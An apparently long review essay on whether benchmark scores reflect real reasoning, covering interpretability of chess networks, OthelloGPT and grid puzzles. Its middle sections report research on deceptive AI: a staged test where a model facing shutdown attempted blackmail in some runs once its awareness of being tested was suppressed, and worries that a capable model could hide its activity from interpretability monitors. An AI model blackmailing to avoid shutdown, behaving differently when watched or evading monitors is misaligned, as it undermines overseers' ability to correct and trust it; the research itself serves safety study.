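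### Whether human exams have the same flaw

A student can pass an exam by cramming old papers, and many examiners see only the final answers. Employers and universities rely on exam results anyway, so it may seem unfair to hold AI systems to a higher standard.

The usual reply is that people are similar enough for a score to support inferences about a person that may fail for a machine. Examiners know roughly how much a person can memorise and which shortcuts candidates can take. They also have a long record of what people who pass can do afterwards. Nobody needs to ask whether a person who plays chess at grandmaster level can say what checkmate is, but Deep Blue played at that level and couldn't.

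Freiesleben recommends starting from a theory of human abilities but admits that applying it to language models is a "non-trivial assumption". Kearns describes one attempt, in which Ilić and Gignac (2024) used results from 591 models to sort benchmark tasks by the abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. They could not get an acceptable fit, and settled for one general factor plus another that mixed reading and writing with specialised knowledge. Kearns adds that the statistics themselves may not transfer, because companies may release only the models that did well in private tests, and the models in use change much faster than a human population does.

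This reply shows that people can't assume the human pattern holds for machines, but it doesn't rule out learning the machine pattern directly. Freiesleben points out that it is easy to give one language model many more tests, whereas psychologists struggle to test the same people on many abilities. Researchers could therefore build a record of which abilities go together in language models, though they would have to keep checking it as training methods changed.

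A shared make-up also helps examiners judge what else a candidate can do more than it helps them work out how the candidate reached a particular answer. Two students can solve the same equation by different methods, or one can solve it while the other remembers the solution from a textbook. Mathematics teachers who want to know how a student got an answer ask to see the working.

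## The view that one must look inside, and the doubt that this will be enough

A chess network can't explain its moves, but anyone who runs it can save every number it computes between the position and the move, change some of them and run it again. Interpretability researchers examine and alter these numbers to learn what a trained network computes. Supporters of this approach think it can settle questions that benchmark scores leave open.

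Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a safety reason for looking inside models. Developers put filters on language models to stop them giving out dangerous information, but they find the tricks that get around those filters only by trial and error. If developers could look inside a model, he argues, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it contains.

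A dangerous model might also match a safe one on every input anyone tests, much as the faulty addition program would usually match the sound one. A commenter raises this worry in response to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

### One position in three versions

An invented chess position illustrates what the methods can do. White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black's king is on g8, behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White is considering Re8, a rook move that checks the king along Black's back rank. Black's other pieces vary.

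| Version | Black's other pieces | Result of Re8 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rook on a7 | Checkmate |
| B | Rook on a8 | Black's rook captures White's |
| C | Rook on a8, knight on b8 | Checkmate, because the knight blocks Black's rook |

A network that plays Re8 in A but not in B may be checking whether Black guards e8. Or it may be following a cruder rule of keeping off the back rank when an enemy rook is there. The cruder rule fails only in C, and interpretability researchers hope to find it before anyone thinks to test C.

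### Reading a fact with a probe

At each layer, a chess network of the kind that Leela now uses holds a list of numbers for every square. A linear probe is a formula that turns such a list, h, into the probability of a stated fact, here that Black guards e8:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The term w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its own weight in w, and the constant b shifts that sum. Researchers run the network on thousands of positions, save h for each one, and label each position by whether Black guards e8. They adjust w and b until p is close to 1 when Black guards the square and close to 0 when it doesn't. They don't change the network, and they test the probe on positions they held back.

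Suppose each list has only three numbers (real ones have hundreds), and h for the square e8 is (2, 1, 0) in version A and (0, 1, 3) in version B. With weights of (−1, 0, 1) and b = 0, the total is −2 for A and 3 for B, which gives probabilities of 12% and 95%.

If the probe also does well on new positions, the information it relies on is present in the network in a simple form, but it may be the wrong information. "There is a rook on the back rank" separates A from B just as well, so the test needs plenty of positions like C. The network may also not use what the probe finds. Whether Black guards e8 follows from the position, so a complex enough probe could work it out from the raw board, even inside a network that had learned nothing. It therefore helps to keep probes simple and to try the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

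### Replacing the activity

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on version B and save its list for e8 at one layer. They then run it on version A, overwrite the list for e8 at that layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish as usual. They measure

effect = P(Re8 in A, with B's list) − P(Re8 in A)

where P is the probability that the network gives the move. Suppose it is 90% in A, 5% in B, and 20% in A with B's list. The effect is a drop of 70 points, out of a gap of 85 between the two versions. Most of whatever puts the network off Re8 in B therefore passes through that list.

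This swap carries over everything that differs between the two lists, including the bare fact that Black's rook is on a different square. A narrower intervention changes only what the probe measures:

new h = h(A) + [(w·h(B) − w·h(A)) ÷ (w·w)] × w

In the example, it turns (2, 1, 0) into (−0.5, 1, 2.5). The probe's total is now 3, as in version B, and everything the probe ignores is unchanged. If the probability of Re8 falls, the network's choice depends on the direction the probe found. Version C is a control, because there Black has a rook on a8 but doesn't guard e8. If the full list from C also lowers the probability of Re8, the network is probably following the crude rule.

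Interventions can mislead too. The altered list may be one that no real position produces, and the network may behave oddly when given it. Even if the move doesn't change, the information may still matter, because it could reach the output by a second route.

### Splitting the activity into features

To use a probe, a researcher must already have a fact in mind to look for. Researchers use sparse decomposition to look for categories that the network formed in training. A single number in the lists rarely has a clear meaning, because a network represents more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition.

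*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes one remedy, the transcoder, which is a simplified stand-in for one block of the network's arithmetic. It takes the block's input x and produces ŷ, an approximation of the block's output y:

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

The first line, the encoder, gives a score to each of thousands of possible features, keeps the K highest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, in the second line, has a fixed list of numbers for each feature, which it multiplies by the feature's score. It then adds up the results, plus a constant. Training adjusts W and b over many positions to bring ŷ close to y.

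In version B, with K set to 2, the scores might be 3.8 for "a rook guards this square", 3.1 for "the enemy king has no escape" and 0.4 for "a knight can give check". The third score becomes zero, and ŷ is computed from the other two. People name each feature by looking at the positions where it scores highest and guessing what those positions have in common. They can then subtract the feature's contribution from the network's activity and see how much the probability of each move changes.

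The guesses are easy to check in chess, because a program can decide whether a rook guards a square. In that network, a feature labelled as marking an opponent's knight matched its label perfectly. Another, labelled as marking a threat of immediate mate by the opponent's queen, matched its label 67% of the time it was active, but was active in only 10% of the cases the label covers. The researchers attribute the 10% figure to labels that are broader than the features. Three chess players still rated the features much more consistent than the network's individual units, at 4.15 against 2.05 on a five-point scale.

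### Why the methods differ as evidence

A probe can show that the information "Black guards e8" is present in the network, and an intervention can show that the network uses it. Researchers have done both in chess networks to find out whether the networks calculate ahead. But even a successful intervention doesn't exclude another rule that affects the same move, or one that takes over in positions nobody has tested. To rule that out, researchers would have to explain nearly everything the network computes. They could then run their explanation in place of the network, without the parts they can't explain, and see whether it still chooses the same moves.

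A transcoder's output ŷ always differs somewhat from the output y it approximates, and that difference could contain an unknown rule. A replacement that agreed with the network on 99% of moves would be a remarkable achievement, but it could still fail to reproduce a fault in the network that decides one game in a hundred.

Readers of Nanda's post argued about how close anyone is to such an account. One suggested that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out any deception hidden in the other 0.1%. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Nanda added that a reconstruction from features may look better understood than it is, because the exact scores can carry extra information and the features may not mean quite what people think.

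AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further and doubts that a short account of a model is possible. It argues that if a few principles explained a model, developers could have built something far simpler, and that any summary must lose the edge cases that matter for safety. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write a complete account of a large network, but it is a weaker objection to partial findings. Researchers can establish that a move depends on whether Black guards e8 without explaining the rest of the network.

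### What one lens found in language models

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used probes, interventions and sparse decomposition to study Anthropic's language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, gives a direction in the model's internal activity for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Activity along that direction tends to make the model write that token, now or later.

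To build the lens, they measured how a tiny change in the activity h at one layer changes the activity at the last layer, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in h)

Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are a rough list of what the model is disposed to output.

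The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Partway through the network, "spider" ranks high among the words read from the model's activity, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activity contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. The answer changed to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

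On 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this one, swapping that step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model works out the animal first, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the "spider" direction contains some of the answer "8".

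For 90 such questions, the researchers also built a probe for the middle step by averaging the activity over texts that implied it and subtracting the average over all the middle steps. They split each probe into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part held only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, yet exchanging it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of questions. Exchanging the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions fixed. Most of what the probe picked up therefore had little effect on the answer.

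They found the same gap with passages in Spanish. "Spanish" was on the list whatever the task. When they replaced it with "French", the model named the wrong language, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They tested only eight passages, though the pattern was consistent.

The absence of a word from the list is also poor evidence that the model isn't using the corresponding information. When the model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks each line at about the right place, so it must be keeping some count of the characters. Yet no numbers appear on the list, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties doesn't move the break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from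 46 to 65.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to write. Doing this over enough layers cut accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step to near zero but barely affected multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This suggests that writing out the steps replaces some of the computation the model would otherwise have to do internally.

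The strongest support for looking inside comes from a staged scenario in which an AI assistant reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared on its list as it read the emails. When the researchers removed those directions and related ones, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. It still refused in the large majority of runs, often on ethical grounds. Removing directions may have side effects, so 13 in 180 is not an estimate of how the model would behave in a real office. But the original score of zero depended partly on the model recognising the test, which the score alone could not have revealed.

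The lens leaves most of the model's activity unread, since its directions account for less than 10% of the variance at any layer. Its word lists also don't show how the words are related, and a concept without a one-token name may not show up clearly. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether the model or the lens is responsible. They do not claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model, because well-practised bad behaviour might bypass these directions, as the character count does.

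This is Anthropic's research on its own models, but *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a commentary by Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated some of the findings on a non-Anthropic model.

### Nanda's case against relying on it

Nanda once believed that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards. He reasoned that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal activity. He now thinks that people who argue this way see the flaws in behavioural tests but overlook equally serious ones in interpretability. The tools make errors and miss features. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy special rules alongside their cleaner structure, and a very capable system might learn to arrange its activity so that the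 tools can't decode it.

He also points out that absence is hard to prove. Finding a feature that carries out the crude back-rank rule would show that the chess network has the rule, but if researchers don't find one, the rule could still be in the part of the network's computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce, or in a feature whose label sounds harmless.

Suppose a network has a 10% chance of containing a bad rule, and a search finds such rules 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 3.2%. To lower it to 0.1%, the search would have to catch 99.1% of such rules. Confirming a detection rate that high would take many networks with known faults. Researchers can plant faults on purpose, and Gurnee and colleagues found "secretly" and "trick" on the list for a model trained to write malicious code. But planted faults may be easier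 to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

One commenter mentioned an Apollo Research probe that reportedly detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations. He thought such confidence was more plausible in a well-studied domain where researchers know the right answers. Chess is such a domain, and researchers have no reason to expect a chess network to disguise its activity. His points about errors and absence still apply to chess networks.

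Another commenter drew a more hopeful analogy from chess. A person can't beat Stockfish in an even game but might win if it started without its queen, and safeguards could give people a similar advantage over a superhuman AI. Others objected that nobody knows how large an advantage people would need, and that such an AI could act outside the rules of the game. One also pointed to a version of Leela trained to play without its queen, with a reported rating of 2000 to 2700 depending on the time limit, which is high enough to beat most amateurs despite the handicap.

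### What partial evidence can add

Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one of several imperfect defences. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls himself a "big convert to probes", which he describes as simple and boring but effective. Introducing the interview, Robert Wiblin says that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead". In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models in favour of work it could validate on current ones. He cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises when it is being tested, in which simply steering the model's activity worked better than more complex methods.

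Probes also use so little compute that they can run while a system is working, although people may not be able to respond as fast as the system acts. A probe that misses many cases can still be useful if it catches some that other checks miss.

In the earlier example, there was still a 3.2% chance of a bad rule after a search found nothing. Suppose a behavioural test would catch 60% of such rules, whether or not the search had missed them. If the test also finds nothing, the chance falls to 1.3%. But if the test cannot detect any rule that the search misses, the chance stays at 3.2%.

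## Whether chess networks calculate ahead or match patterns

An AlphaZero-style policy network learns to imitate a search without running one. It could do this by working out some of the moves that might follow, which researchers call look-ahead, or by recognising features of the current position that usually go with a good move. For example, a knight sacrifice that forces mate might get a high probability because the network has found the mating move, or because placing a knight beside a boxed-in king has usually been strong.

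### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so any human concepts in its network did not come from imitation. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for such concepts by training a probe for each one at each of the network's 20 layers. They repeated this at many stages of a million-step training run. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as king safety, mobility, threats and the total score. Another 116 were mostly narrower, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

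From 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe at layer 10 accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score, but before 16,000 steps it accounted for very little. From about 32,000 steps, many other concepts became easier for probes to detect, and the network's opening moves were also changing fast. When the researchers used human concepts to predict the network's own value output, material (which pieces each side has left) was the best predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

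The probes did badly on some concepts, especially those about pawns, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. The probing method may explain this, because it pushed the probes to use only a few of each layer's 16,384 numbers, and there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

The probes get better, layer by layer, at detecting whether the opponent is threatening mate in one, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead. Some of the probes' mistakes fit that conclusion. In 12 positions, the probe for Stockfish's total score was far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for such captures because its search handles them, but AlphaZero's network apparently does account for them.

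The probe results on mate threats are weak evidence that chess networks calculate ahead. Whether a mate threat exists is a fact about the current position, so a network could detect most threats from common mating patterns. McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes show only a correlation.

### Altering a move that has not happened yet

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) went further in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* by altering the network's activity as well as reading it. They studied the policy network of a Leela version rated above 2600 on Lichess. They count in half-moves (one turn by one player), so the third half-move is the starting player's second move.

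"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used positions where look-ahead was likely. It started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve and those that the main network got wrong. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook mates on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the rook doesn't reach h4 until the third half-move.

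To test this, the researchers made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected the main network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. Then they swapped activity from the changed version into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In the example, swapping activity in the early layers mattered most at h6, where the two boards differed. In the middle layers it mattered most at h4, and in the late layers at g6, where the knight lands.

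The averages showed the same pattern. At layer 10, a swap at the third half-move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

The researchers also studied attention heads, the components that pass information between squares. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the landing square of the third half-move to that of the first. In over 10% of puzzles, cutting this one connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

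Other heads specialise in how one type of piece moves. The researchers found 29 "rook heads", which link squares that are a rook's move apart. When the third half-move was a rook move, they blocked the information these heads carried from the square where the rook would land, and they did the same for knights and bishops. In puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This result is hard to explain by a stored picture of the current position, because the rook isn't on that square yet. The network seems to use its ordinary rook heads as if it were.

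When given the landing square of the first move, a probe on the trained network predicted the landing square of the third half-move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The 92% figure comes from puzzles that the network had solved and that had a single best line, so accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions.

This is strong evidence that the network uses information about a later move in these puzzles. It does not show that the network compares different lines of play, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does. The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, which fits poorly with calculation as people understand it, because a sacrifice is only sound if every reply to it fails. The researchers suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles.

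### Longer lines, and two lines at once

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work on the same network. It reports effects up to "seven moves ahead", but like the earlier work, it counts half-moves, starting with the move about to be played, so the seventh is the player's fourth move. Probes predicted that move's landing square only slightly better than chance.

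The effects depended heavily on the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The fifth half-move had a strong effect when the fourth captured the piece moved on the third, but almost none when the fifth captured the piece moved on the fourth. The head in the twelfth layer was important for the first kind of sequence, especially when it ended in mate, and a different head mattered more when there was no mate. In three-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, no single head stood out.

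The evidence partly supports both accounts. The twelfth-layer head responds to the same pattern of captures whether it comes at the start of a line or two or four half-moves later, so the network has something more reusable than a memory of particular positions. But the network also treats lines ending in mate differently from other lines, which a program that simply calculated would not do, and it uses different parts for different patterns of capture, which such a program would not need.

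Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network divided its probability about equally between two good first moves. Altering the activity at the third half-move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines. The result does show that later moves in both lines matter, but it is weaker evidence that the network weighs one line against the other. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one first move will raise the other.

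Cruz says that the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

### A missed mate in one

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Rui Lin and colleagues tried to follow a decision from the pieces on the board to the move. They studied a newer Leela network, again without search, using transcoders and a similar sparse replacement for the attention heads. Each layer had 16,384 features of each kind, of which 30 were active at any square.

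From these features they built what they call a reasoning pathway, a map of the features that most affect one move. They removed each active feature in turn and kept those with the largest effects on the move's probability, 200 of them in their main example. Then they took these features in pairs, removed the earlier one and measured the effect on the later one:

effect = (later feature's activity after the removal − its activity before) ÷ its activity before

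They drew a link between two features if this effect was large enough, with a cut-off of about 10%.

In the main example, White has a queen on h3, a bishop on d3 and pawns on f6 and g2. Black has a pawn on h7, a knight on g7 and a rook on f7. White can play Qxh7+, taking the pawn with the queen, and this is checkmate. The bishop protects the queen, and Black's own knight stands between the rook and h7. (Version C of the invented position in the previous section turns on the same point, a knight that blocks a rook's defence.)

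The network gave its highest probability to fxg7+, in which the f6 pawn takes the knight with check, and its second-highest to the mate. The researchers traced this ranking to White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. In one test they removed the pawn from the board, and in another they left it there but removed the feature that marks it inside the network.

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn's feature removed |
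|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ (mate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The network did represent the bishop's control of h7, which makes the mate work. Three attention features carry this information from d3 to h7, and cutting that connection in all three lowered the probability the network gave the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this reverses the contribution instead of just removing it, so the smaller drop is the safer measure.

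Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank. It was active on g7 but correctly inactive on h7, since the knight blocks the rook from reaching that square. When the researchers copied the activity to h7, as if the rook did guard the pawn, the probability of mate fell to 9.3%, and a later feature they had labelled as a knight blocking a rook's protection switched off completely. In this position, at least, the network responds to whether the rook guards the square, rather than applying a crude rule against capturing on the rook's rank.

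The g2 pawn matters because it protects White's queen on h3. When Lin and colleagues removed the pawn's feature, a later feature connected with queen exchanges, which tends to be stronger when the queen is protected, fell by 37%. They infer that the network then treated the queen as unprotected and favoured moves that took it elsewhere, including the mate. With the pawn in place, the network treated the queen as safe and favoured the more cautious pawn capture. They describe this preference as giving too much weight to defence.

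The table is good evidence that the pawn's feature tips the decision, since removing it has almost the same effect as removing the pawn. The explanation of how it does so is much less certain. Removing the pawn's feature raised the probability of mate by about 62 points, but pushing down the queen-exchange feature directly, at double strength, raised it by only 3.6. Removing the pawn's feature also shifted a feature for threatened checks from g2 to g7. Copying that feature to g7 lowered the probability of fxg7+ by 3.2 points, out of a total fall of about 35. Most of the pawn's influence probably doesn't pass through either of these features.

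The even split between the moves may also have a simpler explanation. AlphaZero-style training rewards winning but not winning quickly. If fxg7+ also wins, training would have done little to make the network prefer the mate, much as the networks of Ruoss and colleagues drifted between winning plans. The preference for fxg7+ would then be harmless in most games, though it would still surprise anyone who assumed that the network checks for mate.

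Such misses are rare. The network solved 99.6% of 20,000 Lichess mate-in-one puzzles, failing about 80. A program that tried every legal move and tested for checkmate would solve them all, so the network does not reliably carry out even that short calculation. Its accuracy falls to 97.0% for mates in two, 89.0% for mates in three, 77.6% for mates in four and 70.7% for mates in five. Limited look-ahead would produce a decline like this, but so would pattern matching if longer mates resemble each other less.

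Other examples give more support to look-ahead. In one mate in two, White again sacrifices a knight on g6 and then mates with a rook on h4. The pathway for the sacrifice includes features for the rook's attack at h4 and others that carry this information back to g6. This agrees with the result of Jenner and colleagues, who used a different method and network. In a harder position, the network gave 42.7% to a knight sacrifice that was the only move to keep White's advantage. The researchers linked its pathway to an open file for the rook, a later queen check and one of Black's likely replies. This interpretation depends more on how people label the features.

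Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for the network's top two moves across many positions. The 100 most important features for each move overlapped by only 7% on average, and by 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. The network therefore seems to process several candidate moves in parallel, using largely separate features. This separation comes partly from the network's design, because the final score for each move depends only on the squares where the piece starts and lands. Processing moves in parallel also differs considerably from search, in which the program uses the result of examining one move to choose which to examine next.

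### Networks that imitate people

Monroe and colleagues used their Chessformer design both for an engine network and for Maia-3, which predicts the moves that people of a given rating will play. They found many features in Maia-3 that correspond to forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved. To avoid selecting only the best examples, they published the first 20 features from each layer of their transcoder, in arbitrary order.

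These features show that such a network can recognise tactics and locate them on the board. They don't show whether it calculates what happens next, and the researchers call their interpretability results preliminary. Maia-3 also learned from human games, so finding forks and pins in it is less surprising than finding them in a network that taught itself. The engine network may have different features.

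The chess network Maia-3 takes a rating as an input, so a researcher can raise its playing level without changing its weights. Litman (2026) did this with an eight-layer version in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. He collected forks of the king and queen, removed each attention head in turn, and measured the change in the forking move's score. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, giving more weight to heads with larger effects.

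As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved deeper at every step. It shifted by 0.88 of a layer for knight forks and by a little over half a layer for pawn, bishop and rook forks. This does not necessarily mean that a stronger player looks further ahead and that the network uses its later layers to do so. Litman does note the parallel with people, whose planning gets deeper as they gain expertise.

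His other results count against that reading. Quiet moves also shifted deeper, as did blunders, which the network became less likely to play. If the later layers were adding moves to a calculation, longer mates should have shifted more than shorter ones. Mates in one shifted 0.15 of a layer more than the best other move in the same position, mates in two 0.10 more and mates in three 0.12 more, with overlapping margins of error.

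For knight forks, much of the shift came from two heads in later layers whose effect grew four- to eightfold. One of them seems to link valuable pieces to the squares from which a knight could fork them. An early head that contributes to forks by every type of piece stayed about as important. Litman suggests that the network uses more specialised heads at higher ratings. This seems more like better pattern recognition than longer calculation, at least in a network trained to copy people.

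### The Othello test case

The alternative explanation to look-ahead is that a network uses many local rules, each useful in a limited set of positions, and has no general procedure. The clearest dispute about this concerns a network trained on Othello, a game simple enough for researchers to write down everything the network needs to compute. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

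The network, known as OthelloGPT, is a small language model trained to predict legal next moves from lists of moves in random games, without being given the board. The researchers who introduced it in 2023 found that they could still read the state of the board from its internal activity, but only with complex probes, which can compute part of the board state themselves.

Later that year, other researchers found that simple linear probes also work if they are trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The network represents discs this way, so the same computation can serve both players.

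The network also uses this board to predict moves. Baldwin (2024) reports in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* that simple changes along the directions found by probes could edit the internal position almost perfectly, and that the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. To many people, this looked like proof that the network had learned the game and not just a list of tricks.

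It was still unclear how the network works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), an interim report from a training programme led by Nanda, describes many independent decision rules, each covering a small part of the board. An invented example is "if a disc has just landed on a4, b4 holds an opposing disc and c4 holds one of the player's own, change b4". A general procedure would instead start at the new disc, move outwards in each direction and change every opposing disc until it reached one of the player's own. The evidence did not rule out that the network also has such a procedure, but the best guess given in the report was that it has only the rules.

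This finding is compatible with the earlier one, because a network can build a board from local rules and then use that board to choose its moves. Successful edits show that the board affects the output, but not how the network computed the board.

A collection of rules can also be reliable. Every capture in Othello runs along a line from the new disc to another disc of the same colour, at least two squares away. There are 960 such lines, not counting those for new discs on the four centre squares, which are full from the start. A list of 960 rules, one for each line, would therefore make every capture correctly. It would fail only if some rules were missing or wrong, and then only in the positions that needed them.

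Readers of the post also replied that such a collection might be close to the best that the network's design allows. This is plausible because the obvious general method is to replay the game from the beginning, updating the board after each move, and an eight-layer network that makes one update per layer can't make 40 successive updates in a single pass. Readers also suggested looking for "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its examples or learned many special rules finds a more general solution after much longer training.

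*How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) claims that OthelloGPT develops a structured understanding of the game. It reports that early layers detect patterns on the board, deeper layers track how moves change it, and some features correspond to strategic ideas such as the stability of a disc. These findings describe where different kinds of information appear, but they don't settle how the network computes the board, because local rules could be arranged across the layers in the same order.

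The Othello network learned only which moves are legal, so it had no need to look ahead, but it suggests a way to interpret the chess results. The Leela networks could represent and use a later move while relying on many specialised rules to find it. Cruz's results fit this interpretation well, because some heads work at several points in a line of play but only for certain patterns of capture. If this is right, the networks do look ahead in some positions, using learned patterns that involve moves as well as pieces.

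### What the chosen positions leave open

How often chess networks look ahead in ordinary play is unknown. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the main network solved and the weaker one didn't, which favoured sacrifices. In 83% of their final set, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original collection. Their results were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square. A network might look ahead in sharp positions like these but choose most of its moves in quiet positions by general rules of thumb.

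These studies also examined the networks without search. The complete programs calculate ahead explicitly through search. In the missed mate, Qxh7+ had a probability of 28.8%, so a search of several hundred visits would try it early and find a certain win. A complete superhuman chess program therefore does more than match patterns, even if its network does not.

The reasoning pathways are also incomplete. The stand-ins used by Lin and colleagues accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the output of every block they replaced, but they fit attention in the middle layers least well. The measured effects are real, because the researchers made their changes inside the original network. But the g2 pawn may affect the move mainly through the part that the stand-ins could not reconstruct.

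Researchers could help settle the dispute by repeating the swaps on random positions from ordinary games and reporting how often a later move's square matters. More examples of look-ahead in puzzles would add little. Researchers could also build positions where a familiar sacrifice fails because of a single unusual reply. A network that relied on the familiar pattern would still play the sacrifice. If it calculated, it would reject the sacrifice, and altering its activity at the square of that reply should make it play the sacrifice.

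## Whether right answers on specialised tests come from the intended reasoning

Outside researchers can inspect and alter the inside of a chess network, but they can rarely do this with the leading language models. They can still ask a model to state its method, read the steps it writes out, or change a test question so that a suspected shortcut fails.

### Stated rules in grid puzzles

ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are similar to, but easier than, those in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning on which AI models now outscore people.

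In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute gave these puzzles to three reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers asked each model for the rule as well as the finished grid.

The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. In one puzzle, the right answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule: take the values that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This fits the examples and produced the right answer. In an invented row, 1, 4, 7, the middle value is also the second smallest. If the middle colour were coded as 9, the puzzle would be the same to anyone looking at the colours, but the row would be 1, 9, 7 and Claude's rule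 would pick 7.

The team sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong. In the results below, the models could also write and run code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
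| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

The comparison with people is rough, because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids, and because people saw colours, so they had no digits to sort. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if given digits. But they argue that high scores on this same encoding don't support other researchers' claims of humanlike abstraction.

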